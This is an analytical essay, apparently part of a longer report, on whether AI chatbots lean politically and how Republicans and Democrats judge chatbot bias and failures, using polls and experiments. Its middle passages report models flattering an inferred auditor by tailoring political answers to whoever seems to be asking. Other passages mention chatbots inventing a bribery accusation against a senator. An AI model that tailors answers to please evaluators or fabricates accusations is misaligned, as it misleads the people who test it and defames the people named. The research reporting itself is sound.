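Republicans who suspect chatbots of favoring the left have evidence on their side. In June 2026 the Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul published a test of six models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. He used questions from the 2025 study of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results by model:

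| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5 favored abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care, and it gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

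The companies disputed the findings. OpenAI said it could not replicate them, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit does push a model toward picking a side, but Gemini's answers covered both sides within that limit, so it can't be the whole explanation.

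The form of the test matters, as Arya's results show. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles," yet half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an earlier test that used multiple-choice political quizzes. In that test, Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots and landed in the furthest-right category on a Pew Research Center quiz. Grok had moved right on one quiz since earlier testing but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Gab may have changed Arya between the two tests, but it may also be easier to train a model to choose conservative options from a list than to argue like a conservative.

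A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political questions and changed only a short opening line. Without that line, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties. When the line began "As a conservative Republican," the share fell to 14–43%. When it presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

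Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already adapting their answers to an asker they assumed was liberal. When the models were asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, 75% of the time they named the one Democrats favor. When asked who the asker was, they nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a standard test of political bias partly measures a model's tendency to please the tester.

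However, the models also leaned left when the researchers had them answer a retiree, a student doing civics homework and an "ordinary American" instead of an academic. On the 30 most divisive questions, these introductions shifted the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative one did. So people who never mention their politics probably get left-leaning answers, while Republicans who announce theirs may get conservative ones. Two Republicans could therefore disagree about whether the same chatbot is biased and both describe their own experience accurately.

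Conservatives use findings like these to argue that a new incident is part of a pattern. The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political* presents such results as evidence of biases that companies seldom disclose. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, describe a "concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American." In the Post's test, for example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Someone who knows this has good reason to start nearer 0.7 than 0.2 in the example above.

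One reply is that a lean on questions of value is not an error. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers who wrote the Post's questions, told the newspaper that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. A chatbot can favor single-payer health care without saying anything false. The Decoder warns that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so balance would mean treating settled matters as open. That may be true of some questions, but no scientific consensus settles whether to keep the Electoral College. An undisclosed lean can also violate a company's own standard, such as OpenAI's statement that it built ChatGPT "to be objective by default."

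Still, a chatbot's political values are weak evidence of which politicians it will falsely accuse. A May 2026 study by Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), measured factual errors and political lean separately across more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at nearly 52%, and its biased answers mostly favored the right, while those of the other three favored the left. A left lean and a high error rate therefore don't have to go together. To justify treating a made-up bribery claim as part of a pattern, a partisan would need to know how many false accusations chatbots make against politicians of each party.

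### Unequal outcomes under equal rules

A company can treat one party's supporters more harshly overall without treating any individual unfairly. The best evidence comes from social media. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump before the 2020 election and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. JD Vance, while running for vice president, attributed disparities like this to political bias, but Reason magazine questioned that assumption in light of the study.

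The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To guard against liberal bias among fact-checkers, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, and got much the same result. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have led to unequal suspensions. The study doesn't show that Twitter applied such a rule fairly, and the researchers say they can't rule out some bias. They also caution that these users don't represent Americans in general.

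Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar imbalance when users did the judging. They studied Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts. X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of 19,569 notes that met this condition between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans and 30.2% on posts by Democrats.

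Notes proposed on Republicans' posts were more likely to win approval across the political divide than notes on Democrats' posts (10.4% compared with 6.8%), which suggests that the ratio isn't simply a result of Democrats proposing more notes against their opponents. A random sample of posts also indicates that Republicans did not outnumber Democrats on the site. But the sample counts posts, not views, and if Republicans' misleading posts reached more people, they had more chances to receive a note. The ratio is therefore better evidence about which posts get corrected than about how often members of each party post something false.

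The same point applies to chatbots' corrections and refusals. Suppose a chatbot corrects 90% of the false claims that users ask it to confirm, whatever the user's politics. If one party's supporters make 40 such claims per thousand questions and the other's make 10, the chatbot will correct the first group 36 times and the second group 9 times. Members of the first group would be corrected more often, but they would be wrong to infer that the chatbot holds them to a stricter standard. This argument doesn't apply to the invented bribe, because the senator did nothing to cause it.

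### Blame for deliberate steering

Progressives can make another argument from unequal misconduct, this one about owners rather than users. They can argue that an owner who deliberately steers a model toward a political side deserves more blame than one whose model errs by accident. People ordinarily judge intended harm more severely than accidental harm, so a Democrat who is angrier about a slander from Grok than about the same slander from ChatGPT may be judging intent.

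There is some evidence that Grok's answers have been steered. Brookings recounts that after Grok gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization in July 2025, Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and that the next day's version gave low fertility rates instead. The Decoder notes that in the Post's test, Grok's answers leaned left on many topics but were exclusively right-leaning on transgender rights. That position matched Musk's own, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened on purpose.

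But evidence that an owner shaped some answers doesn't establish that he intended a particular falsehood. Grok also makes many ordinary errors, and an invented bribe could easily be one of them. If so, the owner would deserve blame for steering answers in general, and would deserve it equally whether the senator was a Republican or a Democrat.

Conservatives can apply the same principle. Brookings acknowledges that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, "sometimes deliberately so," and suggests that Google's Gemini may have produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis and U.S. Founding Fathers because its developers overcorrected for racial bias. A progressive who blames Musk for steering Grok should therefore be willing to blame Google too if its developers made a political choice, since someone who condemns only the steering that helps the other party is not reacting to intent.

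## The view that the public mostly agrees and politicians supply the conflict

Politicians, company owners and commentators do most of the public arguing over whether Musk or Google has steered a chatbot. Most other Americans may never have taken a side. On this view, a Republican and a Democrat who read about the invented bribe would both call it a serious error, for much the same reasons. They would disagree only after a senator or a talk-show host presented it as an attack on one party. The view claims both that the public shares standards and that leaders create the split, and the evidence for the first claim is considerably better.

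### Judging answers without knowing who made them

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. They then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each. As Justin Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents picked the more biased answer in each pair, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

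Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger left-leaning slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. They thought OpenAI's o3 leaned toward Democrats on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. They thought one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no slant on 21 topics, leaned toward Democrats on six and leaned toward Republicans on three.

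Democrats and Republicans both reported a slant to the left, though Democrats reported a weaker one. Hostile media perception, the tendency to see content as biased against one's own side, can't explain this result by itself, because it would have led Democrats to report a slant to the right.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Respondents rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left despite Musk's "anti-woke" marketing. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in each of the five models that Hall breaks down by party, but Democrats still saw it in three of them. If respondents had known which answers were Grok's, many would probably have expected a right slant, and some might have seen one.

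Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats likewise favored Democratic-slanted answers. This favoritism was mild, but all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher. Part of that preference could arise because people who dislike an answer for other reasons may also call it slanted. Another test avoids this problem because the researchers changed the answers by instructing the models to be neutral. The models then used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. Respondents found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

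Respondents did not see the names, so they could react only to the text. A company's reputation therefore cannot explain the slant that both parties saw or the remaining difference between them. But people who use a chatbot at home know which company made it. To measure how much that knowledge divides the parties, researchers would have to show the same answers to other respondents with the names attached.

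The study also included no slanderous answers, so respondents never had to judge harm to a particular politician. It measured whether people notice a slant, not how strongly they condemn it. In Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's Facebook study, most liberals agreed with conservatives that suppressing conservative news would be biased, but thought it much less serious than conservatives did. Democrats who see that ChatGPT leans left may likewise think the slant less serious than Republicans do.

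### Shared standards for what AI should not do

Large majorities of both parties support protections against deepfakes. In August 2025, Ipsos polled Americans on whether individuals "should be protected," by law or other rules, from unauthorized AI copies of their voice and likeness. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats agreed, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Requiring platforms to remove such deepfakes had the support of 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats.

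Politicians have cooperated on deepfakes too. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who post intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. A Republican and a Democratic senator had sponsored it. Senator Blackburn, who later accused Google of bias over Gemma's false allegations, joined two Democrats and another Republican in introducing a bill to make platforms remove unauthorized deepfakes. So leaders don't always divide the public, at least when a rule protects everyone.

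Partisans may also underestimate how much they agree. In an experiment reported in *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 3,357 Americans made 40,284 decisions about whether to remove hateful social media posts, which varied in features such as target, source and severity. Democrats wanted to remove more posts overall, but the parties largely agreed on which kinds most deserved removal. But Democrats overestimated how willing Republicans were to remove hate speech against white people, and Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to do so.

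If people make the same mistake about AI, they could end up in conflict even without a double standard. A Republican who wrongly believes that Democrats dismiss slander of Republicans has a reason to complain more loudly, to make up for their supposed silence. Democrats who hear only the loudest complaints may then conclude that Republicans care only about their own side.

Majorities of both parties also want more control over AI in general. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers a February and March survey on whether the government has done too little, and Labow's *Most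 adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a September poll on the pace of development. Fox News asked voters in May whether protecting the public should come first. *Trump and AI*, a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, covered whether they put safety or innovation first.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | Protecting the public interest comes first | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
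| *Trump and AI* | Safety comes before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Navigator Research | Wants more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 points |

The gaps between the parties aren't trivial, but most people in each party are on the same side of every question. Democrats aren't always more supportive of regulation, either. In a March 2026 poll described in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. In a University of Maryland survey, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions.

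The parties divide more sharply over AI when it touches an older dispute. About six in ten Democrats in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats care more about limiting environmental harm. In a Politico poll summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Trump's voters were especially likely to stress staying ahead of other countries. Political bias in chatbots also touches an older dispute, since conservatives have complained about liberal media for decades. Agreement about safety therefore may not predict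 how people would react if an AI slandered a senator.

### How leaders turn an open question into a party question

Most people have no settled opinion on a new technical question, such as whether the government should test chatbots for political slant. If the leaders of one party clearly support testing and the leaders of the other oppose it, a voter who trusts her party can adopt its position without studying the matter. People who follow politics closely tend to shift first because they hear the message first. Other voters can then guess their side's position from who is arguing for what, and disagreeing begins to feel disloyal. None of this requires anyone to have used the chatbot. Leaders can also attack the chatbot directly by warning that it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a warning of this kind about ChatGPT.

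The process requires each party's leaders to agree with one another and disagree with the other party's leaders. Republican leaders are divided on AI regulation. Tech Brew (2025) recounts that 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has opposed Trump's attempts to override such laws. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, said in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters mostly reject the idea that no regulation is best. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do."

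Voters have not settled on a party to trust on AI, either. In the poll that Labow describes, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Two other September polls had different parties ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead, whereas Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports a Democratic lead of 42% to 29%. Most voters also think both the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

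Democrats and Republicans disagree much more when a question names a politician. In the Annenberg survey, about 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That gap is 65 points, compared with 24 points on whether the government had done too little. In *Trump and AI*, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points, compared with 7 points on safety.

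These comparisons don't measure the effect of a politician's name, because the questions also differ in other ways. A Republican could want safer AI and believe, without contradiction, that Trump will deliver it. Party loyalty also influenced views on AI less than views on other subjects. The Harris question produced a smaller gap on AI than on any other issue in the survey. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but 42% were unsure about his AI policy.

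### What the pattern over time would look like

If leaders create the split, the parties' supporters should start out close together, or divided in a way that has little to do with their leaders' current positions. The gap should open after the leaders diverge, be widest among people who follow politics closely, and reverse if the leaders swap positions. If supporters are instead reacting to real differences in the models, the gap should change when the models do.

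The evidence so far is mixed. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, which came with a Republican in the White House. The reversal is consistent with people taking their lead from their party, but also with a sensible judgment that the government's ability to regulate AI depends on who is running it.

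Republicans' views on regulation fit this account less well. Trump has argued against slowing AI development, for fear of giving China an advantage, yet 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation in October 2026. Either a president influences his party's voters less than this account implies, or disagreement among other Republicans has weakened his influence. The gap between the parties may still widen, since 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said in a May 2026 poll that their opinion of AI had improved (The Washington Times, 2026).

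There is little direct experimental evidence. In *Valuing Free Speech*, an Oxford master's thesis, Berry found that signals from party leaders had minimal effect on Americans' views on regulating online speech. In the welfare experiment that Ditto and colleagues describe, however, a party's position on a policy had a substantial effect on people's views of it. The results may differ because the parties had fought over online speech for years, so people already knew their side's position before Berry's experiment began. Chatbot failures are a newer issue, so leaders would have more influence on opinion about them, but that is a guess.

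### Where the agreement may give way

Averages can hide a partisan minority who send most of the complaints a company receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 people in each party condemn the slander of a senator at 7 out of 10, whatever the senator's party. The other 50 give it a 10 if the senator is from their own party and a 2 otherwise. The average double standard is then only 0.4 points, and a pollster could fairly report that the public agrees. But if only people who give a 10 write to the company, every complaint will come from the senator's party, and the public will look completely partisan to the company.

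People may also fail to apply their general principles in particular cases. Americans say they support free speech and oppose censorship, but Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* that they censor material that seems harmful and false, which often means their opponents' ideas. The deepfake poll asked about "individuals," so a Republican who agreed might still be amused by a deepfake of a Democratic senator and see no need to remove it.

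People who agree that something is wrong can still disagree about the remedy. Appel, Pan and Roberts found that Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to remove headlines that both considered false. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in ten countries a hateful post and found that ideology helped predict what they wanted done about it, across different targets. Solomon and colleagues found that people agreed about what was worst but differed in a similar way over how much to remove. People who agree on how serious a problem is may therefore want different responses from a company.

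Politicians may also be following their supporters. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in unlabeled answers, without any prompting from politicians. Leaders could still have influenced them earlier, since years of hearing that the media are biased may have taught them what to look for. But a politician who now accuses a chatbot of bias has an audience already inclined to agree.

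## Experiments that vary the political side of an AI system or its misuse

If people judge an AI failure by whose side it hurts, their judgment should change when a researcher changes only the target's party. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this and measures how much blame or punishment people think the failure deserves. The closest experiments vary something else, such as which party misuses AI, which side a chatbot supposedly favors, or which way its answers lean. Their results suggest that people react to politics when someone points it out, but much less when they have to work it out for themselves, and that disapproval seldom leads to punishment.

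### Parties that use AI to deceive

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) came closest to a target-swap test. For the last of three studies, in June 2024, the researchers recruited 4,451 Americans, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Within each group, a random third read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make fictional videos of their opponents saying controversial things or behaving questionably. Another third read the same text about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "using AI is not how political campaigns should act."

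The table shows how much each text raised agreement compared with reading nothing. The videos attack the culprits' opponents, so Democratic videos hurt Republicans and vice versa.

| Respondents | Republicans made the videos | Democrats made the videos | Own side hurt minus other side hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | +0.23 | +0.54 | 0.31 |
| Democrats | +0.84 | +0.56 | 0.28 |
| Independents | +0.62 | +0.50 | |

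The average double standard is about 0.30 points, or 0.17 standard deviations. The paper does not test this average, but a rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.45 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Worry about AI in campaigns also rose more when the other party was the culprit. Republicans' worry rose by 0.43 points when the culprits were Democrats and by a negligible 0.06 when they were Republicans. Democrats' worry rose by 1.02 points when the culprits were Republicans and by 0.68 when they were Democrats.

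The results show a double standard of nearly the same size in both parties, but it is only about a third as large as the average bias in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues. Partisans also showed a good deal of principle. Democrats who read about their own party's fake videos objected to AI in campaigns more than Democrats who read nothing. Republicans who read about their own party's videos also objected more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

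The independents offer a rough baseline for judging whether partisans overreacted or underreacted. Republicans reacted much less strongly than independents to Republican deception, and about as strongly to Democratic deception. Democrats reacted somewhat more strongly than independents to Republican deception, and about as strongly to Democratic deception. If that baseline is right, Republicans were too lenient toward their own side, while Democrats were, if anything, too harsh on the other. But this contrast deserves little weight, because independents have political views too and the gap between them and Democrats is small enough to be chance.

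The experiment still falls short of a target-swap test because the culprit and the target change together, as in the experiment on stolen yard signs. A Republican's extra disapproval could come from dislike of the Democrats who made the videos or from sympathy for the Republicans in them. The experiment also involved a party's misuse of AI, in which the AI did what the campaign wanted, rather than a failure nobody asked for, such as a chatbot inventing a bribe. Finally, the question was about AI in campaigns generally, not about the party in the text. A Republican who learns that Republican campaigns make such videos might object less because the practice seems more normal than he had thought, without excusing anyone in particular.

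### Disapproval without punishment

People who disapproved of the fake videos did not think much worse of the party that made them. Democrats' rating of their own party fell by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale after they read about Democratic deception, and Republicans' rating of theirs rose by 0.06 after they read about Republican deception. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Independents didn't significantly lower their rating of either party. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, and ruled out changes larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation wherever they had found no significant effect.

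In one exception, Republicans who read about Democratic deception rated the Democratic Party 0.19 points lower than other Republicans did (p = 0.023). Democrats showed no matching drop in their rating of the Republican Party, but that rating had less room to fall because it already averaged 1.95, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

Evidence from India is similar. Neyazi, Tan and Kuru gave 1,627 people news stories about the spread of deepfakes in the country's 2024 election campaign. Stories about the other side's use of deepfakes did not polarize people's attitudes toward coalitions, parties or leaders. A fake video may hurt the reputation of the person it depicts more than that of the people who made it. In experiments by Barari, Lucas and Munger, seeing a deepfake worsened opinions of the politician it depicted, about as much as other kinds of fake news did, according to WashU.

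Some people turned against the technology rather than the party. In the second study by Jungherr and colleagues (1,985 people), 38% of those who read a text blaming candidates from all parties wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the third study, the text named one party, and the increase was clear only among Democrats.

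| Respondents | Support for a halt, no text | After Republican deception | After Democratic deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 28% | +12 points | +7 points |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 points | +5 points (not significant) |

Independents' support rose by 3 or 4 points, which was not significant either. Republicans started out more favorable to a halt, and their support did not clearly change. The evidence that deception by either party makes Americans want to restrict AI is therefore limited to Democrats, and the effect on them may be larger when Republicans are the culprits.

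Participants also rated whether AI regulation should focus on safety (1) or innovation (7). Democrats who read about Republican deception moved 0.28 points toward safety. Republicans who read about Republican deception moved 0.27 points toward innovation, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With so many outcomes and groups, one such result could easily be a fluke. But it resembles a finding by Baum and colleagues that Republicans wanted less regulation of targeted Facebook ads after being told the ads had helped their party.

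A campaign that uses an AI company's video generator to smear an opponent may lose almost no public support, while the company faces more demands for restrictions, mostly from one party's supporters.

### Telling people that a chatbot is against them

Other experiments keep the AI's behavior the same and change what people believe about its politics. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person then had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief without making anything up.

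Before the conversation, a random quarter of the participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their side, with Republicans told that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Another quarter read the same warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Republican version mentioned that he had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden and showed him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. The Democratic version mentioned his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and showed him with Trump. The photographs and the facts about Altman were genuine, so a critic could use true information to portray OpenAI as either party's enemy.

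The remaining participants read either nothing or a general caution that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a partisan direction. Among those who read nothing, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points after the stronger partisan warning, which reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%), and by 0.93 points after the milder one, a 23% reduction. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. The general caution made almost no difference.

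The effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but Democrats responded just as readily once they had a reason to think so.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge which participant argued more, then combined these judgments into a score for each person. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or brushing ChatGPT's points aside. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning best, since people who want to protect a belief have a reason to work on counterarguments.

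People may also have been reacting to the warning out of reasonable caution, since someone who learns that a source is slanted against her views has good grounds to question it harder, whatever she would like to be true. Some of the study's findings also make the loyalty explanation less secure. The warning did not have a significantly larger effect on strong partisans than on weak ones, or on people who were more hostile toward the other party. Those people should have resisted most if they were trying to defend their party. The warning also worked whether or not the person's party favors the mistaken belief.

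More important, the experiment can't reveal a double standard, because no Republican read that ChatGPT leaned right and no Democrat read that it leaned left. People might have argued just as hard with the chatbot if told it favored their own side, since any specific, well-documented bias is a reason for caution. The general caution doesn't settle this, because it gave readers little to be cautious about. A fifth group, warned that the chatbot was biased against the *other* party, would have made the experiment close to a target-swap test of a slant.

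ChatGPT followed the same instructions in every group of the experiment and argued for the position most economists hold. A short message alleging bias still made people resist ChatGPT more, trust AI chatbots slightly less and be less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. This matters for accountability because a politician who accuses a company of bias may lower confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

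### Naming the model

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which way the answers leaned. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, provide some evidence about what happens when people learn the name. They showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and compared reactions to Grok with reactions to Perplexity, an AI search tool that also answers questions on X. They preregistered the experiment, committing to its design and analysis in advance.

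The fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional human fact-checkers do in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity. General distrust of AI can't explain this difference, since both tools are AI. The most likely explanation is reputation. Many people associate Grok with Elon Musk, while few probably associate Perplexity with any political side.

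The same researchers collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, which were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator, a news site, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined the platform. Users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of users who asked Perplexity. Both bots answer on the same site, so convenience alone doesn't explain the difference.

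Even Grok, which some Republicans prefer, rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, as did Perplexity. Users from both parties also asked about Republicans' posts more often. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time, so users who dislike one bot's answer may get one they prefer from the other.

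Grok's accuracy gives only limited support to the argument that some people distrust it because it deserves less trust. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7%, while human fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The difference between the bots is too small to justify much of a difference in trust. Versions of Grok that software developers can use directly agreed with the human checkers more often than the bot on X did, so the name alone is a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Still, accuracy isn't the only ground for trust. A Democrat who knows that Musk has intervened in Grok's answers may reasonably worry that he will do so again, even if the bot has been about as accurate as Perplexity so far.

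The experiment varied the source and whether people knew it, and it measured belief, not condemnation of a failure. But the results make it more plausible that the same invented bribe would divide the parties more if it were attributed to Grok than to a system nobody associates with politics.

### When a slant looks like objectivity

*How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 people in total, using politically biased text and images. Participants who thought the bias matched their own politics accepted and relied on the AI more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive phone functions and to endorse its use in approving loans or moderating social media.

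Messer's explanation is that people see the AI as a social actor, something like a person, and take its agreement with them as a sign of objectivity. If that is right, it affects the earliest step of accountability, because a Democrat who regards a left-leaning answer as objective sees no bias to report. People who condemn political bias in principle could then overlook bias that favors their own side.

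However, the result depends on the alignment that participants perceived. People who already like a chatbot may be quicker to assume that it shares their views, so acceptance may partly cause the perceived alignment. The outcome is also willingness to use the AI, not blame. A Republican can decline to let a left-leaning chatbot moderate social media without thinking that anyone should punish the company that made it.

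### Slants that work on both sides

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found partisans surprisingly insensitive to a chatbot's politics, whereas in the evidence so far they had appeared sensitive to it. The researchers instructed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally, then had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult it without telling them about the instructions.

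In one task, participants played a mayor dividing funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. Participants moved toward the model's politics even when they belonged to the opposite party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

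In the other task, participants discussed obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is legally harder to end. Democrats again moved toward the conservative model's position. The liberal model lowered both parties' support for policies that conservatives favor, but it did no more to raise support for policies that liberals favor than the neutral model, which had already moved people in that direction.

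Participants who recognized that the model was biased were influenced no less than those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced somewhat less. Neither comparison is experimental, since the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a bias or to know about AI. Still, the first result is a reason not to assume that people who recognize bias will resist it, let alone complain about it. About half the participants in the budget task asked the model for its opinion, so they may have treated it as an adviser who was entitled to one.

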